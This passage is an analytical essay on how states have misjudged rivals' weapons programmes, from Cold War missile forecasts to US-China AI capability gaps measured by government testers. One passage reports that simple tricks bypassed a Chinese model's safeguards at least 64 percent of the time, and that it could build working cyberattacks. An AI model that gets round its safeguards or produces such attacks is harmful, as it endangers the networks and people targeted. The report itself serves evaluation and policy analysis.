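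Secrecy can even push estimates down, because analysts can't count programmes they haven't found. If a rival has ten secret projects of equal size, and analysts find six and overrate each by half, their total is equivalent to nine projects, which is still an underestimate.

### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

In the early 1970s, many American critics of defence spending thought the United States was racing against itself. They argued that officials exaggerated Soviet plans, built weapons to match, and then found that the Soviet Union had built less than they feared. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested this claim in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) by comparing 51 official forecasts, made between 1962 and 1971, with the missiles and bombers that the Soviet Union actually deployed.

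| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Middle of the range too high | Middle of the range, as average share of the actual force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

Wohlstetter took these figures from the annual statements in which defence secretaries justified their budgets, although Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, describes them as coming from intelligence reports. Wohlstetter chose the statements partly because the secretary had said that the top of his range was higher than anything in the intelligence estimates. The top of the range was therefore close to a planning figure and should usually have been too high. Instead, it was too low in 42 of the 51 cases, or about four in five, whereas a ministry that planned for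 the 80th percentile would expect to fall short about one time in five.

If the forecasts had been independent and as likely to be high as low, the chance of two or fewer high ones would be less than one in a trillion. But they weren't independent, because officials forecast the same Soviet build-up year after year, and one mistaken idea could spoil dozens of forecasts. The table is therefore strong evidence that officials made one long-running error, but much weaker evidence that they generally forecast too low.

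Wohlstetter thought the mistaken idea was American. Many strategists believed a country needed only enough missiles to destroy a few enemy cities, and assumed Soviet leaders agreed. In 1965, when the Soviet Union had roughly 200 intercontinental missiles, McNamara said there was no sign that it wanted a force as large as America's. By October 1972, it had about 1,500 intercontinental missile launchers. Whenever construction paused, perhaps because of winter weather or the approach of a new model, some officials and commentators concluded that the build-up was ending.

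American officials assessed existing Soviet construction quite well. Their estimates of how many missiles would come from launchers already being built were within about 3 percent of the actual number. Satellites could not show what Soviet leaders would order next, and that was what officials got wrong.

### The replies

Wohlstetter's critics answered with forecasts that he had left out. *Foreign Policy* printed several of their comments with the second part of his argument, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974). Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official who was broadly sympathetic to Wohlstetter, recalled a forecast of some 2,000 long-range Soviet anti-missile interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974, the Soviet Union had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones that analysts could identify.

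The United States had responded to the forecast by putting several warheads on each missile, and Nitze thought the Soviet Union then dropped its plans because the interceptors would no longer work. If so, the forecast failed partly because Americans acted on it. A historian who calls it a simple overestimate may be wrong about what the Soviet Union would otherwise have built.

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone accused Wohlstetter of attacking a straw man, saying that no serious analyst thought the United States always overestimated. They also objected that he counted launchers and ignored what the missiles could do. Officials had expected Soviet missiles to become accurate and carry multiple warheads sooner than they did, so they might have underestimated the number of missiles while overestimating the threat. Officials had also expected China to deploy intercontinental missiles in significant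 numbers from the mid-1970s. By 1974, the forecast was 20 to 30 before the end of the decade.

Halperin and Stone then described a pattern that fits the record better than either slogan. Americans were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could invent something, too quick to assume that it could then mass-produce it, and later surprised by how long production went on. As an example of the first error, in September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. If the pattern holds for AI, a government will doubt that a rival has made a breakthrough, and then expect the rival's army to use it sooner than it will.

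Wohlstetter believed that officials sometimes guessed high, sometimes low, and sometimes got it right. He warned against swinging from underestimates to extreme overestimates, but the United States soon made that mistake. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that some intelligence projections of the 1970s had predicted that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 warheads on intercontinental missiles by the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union declared about 6,600 in 1990.

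### The bomber gap

At an air show in 1955, the Soviet air force flew its new Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in several formations, apparently using the same ten aircraft each time. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some bombers in any air force are always under repair, analysts assumed that the total might be 40. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes how this display led to three years of overestimates.

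American forecasters came to expect nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). Soviet factories built fewer than 100 Bisons, and the air force kept about 100 of another heavy bomber, the Bear. The article attributes the overestimate to mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do what one's own country would do. The United States relied on long-range bombers, so its analysts assumed the Soviet Union would too.

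American analysts warned in their March 1956 estimate that it could prove wrong if Soviet leaders decided to concentrate on missiles instead of bombers, and by the late 1950s they had. The correction began in July 1956, when U-2 spy planes photographed nine long-range bomber bases. The photographs showed no Bison bombers, although the US Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100. By 1958, the official projections were close to reality.

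### The missile gap

The next scare began when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, the SS-6, in August 1957. That October, a version of it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Khrushchev boasted in February 1959 that mass production had begun. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), an internal history by Parkinson and Potter.

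Analysts knew that Soviet engineers were still testing the SS-6, and they reasonably concluded that the armed forces would deploy it widely. But the missile was enormous and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for something better. The joint estimates of the American intelligence agencies came down in two steps:

| Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles | Estimate of February 1960 | Estimate of June 1961 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual number |
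|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 50–100 | 10–25 (at the time of writing) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 100–200 | No figure | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

Some CIA analysts had noticed the lack of evidence earlier. In 1960, Roland Inlow calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and nobody had seen signs of them. A review of about 95 suspected launch areas confirmed only one, the test range. The Air Force replied that the spy planes were photographing the wrong places. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the agencies had to prove a negative, which they could do only by looking everywhere missiles might be.

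Satellites made that possible. One returned its first usable pictures of the Soviet Union in August 1960. By the following summer, better pictures showed analysts what a launch complex looked like, so they could rule out many of the places on their list. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

The Air Force kept its forecast high the longest. In September 1961, it still expected about 250 launchers by mid-1963. Bird and Bird connect the services' figures with their budgets, since a large Soviet missile force would justify more American missiles and bombers. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and their estimates were the lowest. But in August 1960 even they chose a forecast of 200 launchers for mid-1963, more than double the real number. The shared belief that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6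 can explain that overestimate, but Air Force self-interest can't.

The political scientist Jonathan Renshon studied the missile gap in 2009 as a case of biased overestimation. "Biased" is a fair word, since the forecasts all erred in the same direction, but the evidence suggests that the bias had at least two sources, and only one was that some people stood to benefit from a high figure.

The same analysts underestimated the Soviet Union's shorter-range missiles. The September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, put the number of medium-range launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Europe, and acknowledged that Soviet planners apparently wanted more than the Americans had supposed. Wohlstetter calculated that American forecasts for 1963 were too low for medium- and intermediate-range launchers by about as much as they were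 too high for intercontinental ones. American analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union would give priority to hitting the United States.

British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, were more accurate about intercontinental missiles but relatively inaccurate about shorter-range ones. Soviet secrecy was the same for everyone, so it can't have determined whether each estimate was too high or too low.

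### Weapons that outsiders missed

States stage air shows to look strong, but the Soviet Union disguised its biological weapons programme as a drug industry. In the early 1970s, about the time it signed the treaty banning such weapons, it created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat's secret work and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

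Western agencies suspected the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, particularly after anthrax killed more than 60 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some eminent American scientists found that plausible. Western governments grasped the scale of the Soviet programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

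Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, defected to the United States a few years later and described the opposite error on his own side. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek and his colleagues took it for granted that it was still making them in secret. He changed his mind in December 1991, after touring American sites and finding no evidence of a weapons program. Each country had assumed that the other behaved more or less as it did, so the Americans underestimated what the Soviets were doing and the Soviets overestimated what the Americans were doing.

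Iraq's nuclear programme also escaped most of the world's attention. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began trying to enrich uranium secretly. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list had two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than 20, and described 16 of them as main facilities. One of Iraq's methods used calutrons, machines with huge magnets, which had helped to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The United States stopped using them for enrichment after the Second World War because they were inefficient, and few analysts expected anyone to revive them. In June 1991, after a defector described the programme, inspectors caught up with a convoy carrying the equipment away and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

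### Iraq before 2003

Eleven years later, the error was in the opposite direction. An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the nuclear claim. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for more than a year. In 2004, it reported that it had found no stockpiles of banned weapons and that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

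The earlier failure contributed to the later one. In 1991, analysts had missed a programme that Iraq was hiding, so in 2002 they tended to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good hiding. With inspectors gone since 1998, they had little new information to correct this assumption. Outsiders had limited information about Iraq on both occasions, but by 2002 analysts were most anxious to avoid underestimating it again.

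Wohlstetter similarly thought that embarrassment over the missile gap encouraged officials to guess low in the 1960s. If he is right, a government's last famous mistake may be a better guide to the direction of its next one than how much it can see of its rival.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The closest precedent in computing differs from these cases because Japan announced it publicly. In October 1981, Japanese officials and engineers invited foreign researchers to a conference in Tokyo and described a ten-year plan to build a computer designed for AI. They called it the fifth generation because earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors and increasingly dense chips. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set up an institute called ICOT in April 1982. Its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, staffed it largely with young engineers on loan from Japan's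 big electronics companies.

Fuchi's team bet on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, the computer infers that Socrates is mortal. Computers of the time could make perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 such inferences a second. The plan called for 100 million to 1 billion, with many processors working on parts of a problem at once. The team hoped the machines would understand speech, interpret pictures, hold conversations and translate between languages.

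Foreigners had reason to take the project seriously. An earlier MITI project had helped Japanese companies catch up in chipmaking, and by the early 1980s they sold most of the world's newest memory chips. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan might do the same with machines that processed knowledge. They argued that wealth and power would go to whoever had the best of these machines, and that the United States risked becoming the first great post-industrial farming society.

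Governments and companies in the West responded quickly:

| Programme | Start | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the Pentagon's DARPA | 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a joint laboratory of American companies | 1983 | Tens of millions of dollars a year from its members |
| Alvey Programme, Britain | 1983 | £350 million over about five years, including £200 million from the government |
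| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) in its first phase, half of it public |

Congress also relaxed competition law in 1984 so that rival American companies could do research together more easily. The programmes in the table, excluding the companies' joint laboratory, came to roughly $2.7 billion at the exchange rates of the time. The Japanese government spent about $400 million on the Fifth Generation over its ten years.

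Fear of Japan accounts for only part of that money. DARPA's managers wanted to fund machine intelligence anyway, and the Japanese project helped them persuade Congress. ESPRIT's founders worried at least as much about American companies, especially IBM. The link is more direct in Britain, where a delegation to the Tokyo conference came home alarmed and the government then appointed the committee that proposed the Alvey Programme.

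ICOT achieved some of what it promised. Its largest machine had 512 processors and reached roughly 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the planned range. Its researchers did respected work on programming languages for parallel computers, and one of their theorem-proving programs settled some open questions in algebra. But the machines could not converse or translate as the planners had hoped, and few companies wanted to buy them. Ordinary workstations, with mass-produced chips that improved every year, soon ran similar programs well enough and far more cheaply.

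In 1992, MITI offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. Fuchi complained that outsiders had exaggerated the project's aims from the start and were now blaming it for missing them.

Opacity probably did not cause this overestimate. ICOT published its research and welcomed visitors, and some foreigners worked there. Nobody, including Fuchi, knew whether logic programming would lead to intelligent machines, so spying on ICOT would not have settled the question. Foreign alarmists treated a published goal as a forecast, and took Japan's success in improving memory chips, a known product, as evidence that ICOT would succeed in inventing a new one. Worries about Japanese supercomputers, which also improved on known designs, proved better founded. By the early 1990s, Fujitsu and NEC were making some of the fastest in the world.

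Western planners were just as optimistic about their own machines. DARPA wanted a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. Its experimental vehicle could eventually follow roads at low speed, but shadows and changes in the light caused errors. The Americans had overestimated what anyone could do with the AI of the 1980s, so inspecting the Japanese laboratory more closely would probably not have helped them much.

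The comparison with AI today is imperfect because a government can now try a rival's released models, whereas in 1982 it could only read ICOT's plans. But the results of a company's next research project may be as uncertain as ICOT's were.

### What went with each kind of error

Most of the overestimates began with something impressive that people could see, such as a bomber, a rocket or a conference. Observers then assumed that large numbers would follow, or that a research plan would produce what it promised, and the rival often encouraged these assumptions. Iraq in 2002 is an exception because no new demonstration caused the alarm, though memories of what Iraq had once hidden had a similar effect.

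Underestimates were more common when a state hid its work inside civilian industry or used a method that outsiders thought obsolete. They also occurred without secrecy, when a state kept building for longer than anyone expected. The United States underestimated the Soviet missile buildup of the late 1960s even though the new silos were visible to its satellites throughout.

Mirror-imaging, the tendency to see rivals as copies of oneself, can cause both overestimates and underestimates. It led Americans to expect too many Soviet bombers in the 1950s and too few Soviet missiles in the 1960s, and it led Soviet scientists to believe in American biological weapons that didn't exist. To predict whether a government with this tendency will guess high or low, an analyst would also have to know what that government is doing itself.

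These cases can't show how often each error occurs. People remember them because they influenced wars, elections or large budgets, while estimates that were about right get less attention. Most of the cases also involve American estimates, partly because the United States has declassified so many.

Historians are more likely to discover overestimates than underestimates. An overestimate tends to be exposed when the expected weapons fail to appear, but a hidden programme may stay hidden if nobody defects. For example, if 20 estimates were too high and 20 were too low, and historians discovered 80 percent of the high ones and 40 percent of the low ones, they would find 16 overestimates and 8 underestimates. They might then conclude that governments overestimate twice as often as they underestimate, although the two errors were equally common.

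## What the United States and China have believed about each other's AI

Outsiders can partly check how American and Chinese AI compare, because companies release models that anyone can test. Analysts usually express the result as a gap in months. If a Chinese model released in June scores the same as an American one released the previous December, China is six months behind at that point. The gap then grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model appears.

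Epoch AI calculates that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. We can check earlier guesses about who was ahead against these figures, but only for models that companies have released.

### Warnings that China would lead

In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That November, Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He was paraphrasing the Chinese plan, which he thought credible, and he treated its targets as a forecast, as Western readers of Japan's Fifth Generation plan had done. Chinese companies soon ranked among the best in the American government's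 face recognition tests. But no Chinese laboratory had a model that matched OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and American companies still made all the frontier models in 2025.

Schmidt later chaired a national commission on AI, which warned in March 2021 that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change. That forecast was more careful, and nobody can check it until 2031. In October 2021, Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the *Financial Times* that the United States would have no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years, and that the contest was already over. Thirteen months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Chinese companies spent the following year trying to match it.

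Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the same newspaper in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race. He softened this within hours, saying China was "nanoseconds" behind. At the time, Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips to China, and Huang argued that American restrictions were helping Chinese competitors.

Qian asks why such warnings persist when tests keep placing Chinese models months behind, and argues that people mistake plans for achievements and single examples for the state of the whole country. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Several well-known researchers have returned to China, yet of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. These figures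 are good evidence against the prediction that China will take the lead next year, but weaker evidence against a forecast about 2031, by which time China may be making many more chips.

### Guesses that China was years behind

After ChatGPT's release, the mistake was to overestimate the American lead instead. In April 2024, Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said China was about two years behind. A month later, Schmidt put the American lead at two or three years. Both estimates were well above 14 months, the largest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

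Tsai's company was building some of China's best models, so Chinese secrecy can't explain why he was wrong. That July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. Six months later, DeepSeek changed many people's minds about the gap.

### The DeepSeek surprise

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek reported scores level with those of OpenAI's o1. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value, the biggest one-day loss in American stock market history, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and people began saying that China had caught up.

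Very little of this had been secret. Before that week, anyone who was interested could have known the following:

- **2023.** Chinese journalists profiled DeepSeek in the year of its founding. They described its aim of building artificial general intelligence and its new office of 1,950 square metres. The hedge fund that owned it, High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export.
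- **May 2024.** DeepSeek released a model called V2 at such a low price that China's largest technology companies had to cut theirs.
- **November 2024.** It put a preview of R1 online, where anyone could try it.
- **December 2024.** Schmidt said on American television that China had caught up remarkably in the past six months, and named DeepSeek as an example. On 26 December, the company released V3, the model underneath R1, with a technical paper that included the famous cost figure.

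The stock market therefore took a month to react to a number that was already public. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* adds that the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek several times, and that some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot in autumn 2024. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations still said they were surprised, as did many leading American developers. The article infers that intelligence agencies had not followed up their first research with a warning, but this is a guess because most of their work is classified. China also had many AI companies, and the important one is easier to identify in hindsight.

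The surprise is poor evidence that opacity makes states overestimate each other. Americans had underestimated a company that published its methods, mostly because they had not been paying attention and expected export controls to hold China back.

They then overread the cost. DeepSeek's paper on V3 gave this calculation:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour ≈ $5.6 million.

That is what it would cost to rent the chips for one training run. The paper stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out the price of buying the hardware. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million at $30,000 each. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company and its owner had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in all. Many people also took the figure as the price of R1. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000, which also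 left out research.

Commentators compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending in total. A fairer comparison is with the cost of one American training run. Amodei wrote that January that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that cost $30 million would cost about $9 million ten months later. In this example, DeepSeek's $6 million beat the trend by a factor of less than two. Amodei was a competitor arguing for stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement, but DeepSeek's paper supports his main point.

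In about a week, American opinion went from believing that China was years behind in AI to believing that it had caught up. Both views were wrong, since OpenAI had previewed o1 four months before DeepSeek released R1. 80,000 Hours calls the claim that China had caught up half right, because Chinese models are still about six months behind almost two years later.

The American government could have settled some of this quickly. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main tester of AI models, evaluated R1 within a week of its release. The results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them.

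### What the American government measured

In autumn 2025 CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The tests did find that the models lagged, but "far behind" is too vague to verify. Lutnick's remark also shows that officials can gain by making a rival look weak rather than strong, since he wanted credit for an American lead and hoped to discourage customers from buying Chinese products.

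In the spring, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own published scores implied a gap of about two months.

To compare models across many tests, CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for school exams. It gives every model a score and every task a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best explain which models solved which tasks:

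odds of success = 10^((model's score − task's difficulty) ÷ 400).

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. The individual results are much less uniform:

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
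| SMT 2025, school mathematics | Public | 96% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | Public | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, programming | Public | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking | Public | 32% (partly estimated) | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | Mostly private | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench, programming | Private | 44% | 78% |

One explanation is that models were trained on the public questions or similar ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's model also did badly on the public hacking test. DeepSeek also chose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing any scores.

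CAISI may itself be biased, because it answers to the Commerce Department. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares CAISI's results with those of Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm, which found the gap holding steady while CAISI found it widening.

### GLM-5.2 and its successors

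In January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of the Beijing company Z.ai, told a conference there that the gap with the United States might be widening. On 16 June, his company released GLM-5.2, which many Americans took as a sign that it was narrowing. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported Silicon Valley praise for the model, which was said to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own. Z.ai itself placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

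CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model whose weights anyone could download, but less capable than Z.ai's comparison implied. Overall, it was similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, both scored about 91 percent, so someone who looked only at that test would have thought Z.ai had understated its model's capability.

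The gap was smaller for cyberattack, where CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported similar results from the institute's own tests, with a gap of four months on short tasks and just under seven months on a long simulated attack against a company network. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. It had not tried hard to get the best out of the downloadable models, so the true gaps may be slightly smaller.

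Two more Chinese models followed that summer. Sacks called Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, "concerning" after it topped a leaderboard for web programming, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). He blamed American regulation and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." A week after the release, the British and American testers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, with 41 flaws to exploit, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so about 20 times. By September, newer American models had pushed it from third to ninth place in Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to The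 Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. The table sets what the developers claimed beside what government testers found:

| Model | Developer's claim | Government test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Level with models about two months old | Level with GPT-5 overall | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding | Level with GPT-5.2 overall and Opus 4.6 in cyber | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
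| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Behind the two best American models, ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Well below the frontier in cyber | No figure |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws, well behind at exploiting them | Behind the frontier in cyber | About 4 months |

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent for finding flaws, against 83.8 for Mythos 5, but only 54.4 percent for exploiting them, against 78.0, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A reader who saw only the scores for finding flaws would think China had drawn level, so a company can be honest and still give a misleading headline. The NIST estimate of four months comes from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

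### Six months and three percent

GLM-5.3 is the best recent case for thinking that Americans underestimate China. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could do much the same. In their tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64 percent of the time.

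In November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited this in a joint report and concluded that Americans could no longer assume China was "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. The correction to the gap is small, from six months to about four. The loss of safety matters more, because an American company could keep Mythos Preview from the public, but nobody could take back the weights of a similar model once Z.ai had released them.

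According to the same report, much of China's apparent progress comes from distilling American models. Distillation, like the rest of what ChinaTalk calls "drafting," would help China keep up more than take the lead.

Other recent figures seem to contradict one another. In April, Stanford University's annual AI report put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, repeated the figure and called it the lowest on record.

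A gap of 3 percent and a gap of several months can both be correct. The 3 percent came from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Scores end up close together when a test is easy enough for both models to do well. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 3 points in school mathematics but by 34 points on PortBench. An American official could cite the mathematics result to raise the alarm or the PortBench result to boast.

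The latest estimates still put China more than half a year behind. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours estimated the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model 47, and that China's lag might grow to nine months. Sacks's June estimate of six to nine months looks about right, although a year earlier he had said three to six.

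### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these figures compare released models. The gap between the best models that each side has, released or not, is

gap between released models + American delay − Chinese delay,

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If the released gap is six months, and American companies hold their models back for three months and Chinese ones for one, the real gap is eight months. If Chinese developers held theirs back for six months, it would be three.

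Americans know that their own companies have stronger models than the public can use, but it is unclear whether China does too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good", and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise.

The leading Chinese start-ups appear to hold their models back only briefly. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights ten days after its launch. Z.ai withheld those of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and said it was using the time for safety tests. These companies earn little, so they need to show customers and investors their best work. They also have less computing power to spare for models they keep private, since 80,000 Hours estimates that America has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. None of this rules out a stronger model in a government laboratory.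 The House committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it does, the public models will become a worse guide to the private ones.

### What the two armed forces think

For military AI, the evidence comes mostly from the writings of officers and analysts, plus some purchase records. In 2017, the CNAS researcher Elsa Kania found that Chinese military thinkers were following American plans for AI closely and feared falling further behind. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program had strongly impressed them by beating a champion of the board game Go in 2016, because they saw Go as a contest of strategy, although the win was little evidence of what American weapons could do.

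Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied Chinese-language sources more systematically. In 2020, Ryan Fedasiuk found that Chinese authors discussed AI as a way to offset American strengths, such as submarines, and that some worried about an arms race. The following year, Fedasiuk and two co-authors examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. They estimated that China's military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and thought this was roughly comparable to American spending. Contracts show what a military wants to buy and how much it pays, but not whether the equipment works.

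*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET study by Sam Bresnick, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in which defence experts complained of poor military data, weak sensors and networks, inadequate testing, and systems that commanders could not trust. American officers have much the same complaints about their own forces.

These articles fit the idea that each side sees its own AI's failures more clearly than its rival's, but they don't prove it. The articles may be correct that China has the bigger problems, and an officer who describes a shortage may be hoping for money to fix it. Chinese censorship also limits what anyone can publish.

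A 2026 CNAS report puts China's AI three to 12 months behind America's. According to a Chinese translation on the website Huxiu, the report says Chinese models are good enough to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses have kept the armed forces from using them widely. The translation's Chinese editors don't dispute that Chinese models have improved quickly, and they describe China as one of the world's leaders in AI. They object to American motives, which testing a model could not settle, and introduce the report as the work of American hawks who list threats to persuade their government to hold China back.

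The House report has an annex on Z.ai's links with the Chinese military's cyber force and a second, classified annex, so Congress may know more about this than the public does.

The table marks each judgement by how it rated the rival, except for Tsai and Tang, who were rating their own country's AI:

| Verdict | Judgement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimate | Schmidt, 2017: China will be better by 2025 | Every frontier model was still American |
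| Overestimate | Chaillan, 2021: the contest is already over | American companies led the next wave of AI, beginning with ChatGPT |
| Overestimate | Many commentators, January 2025: China has caught up | Later tests put it about four to eight months behind |
| Overestimate | Huang, 2025: China is nanoseconds behind | The gap was still months |
| Underestimate | Tsai and Schmidt, spring 2024: China is two or three years behind | The gap since 2023 has never exceeded 14 months |
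| Slight underestimate | The assumption that China is safely six months behind in cyber | GLM-5.3 was about four months behind |
| About right | Sacks, June 2026: a lead of six to nine months | Tests in 2026 gave about six to eight months overall |
| Undecided | The national commission on AI, 2021: China could overtake within a decade | The decade ends in 2031 |
| Undecided | Tang, January 2026: the gap may be widening | It narrowed with GLM-5.2 and may since have grown |
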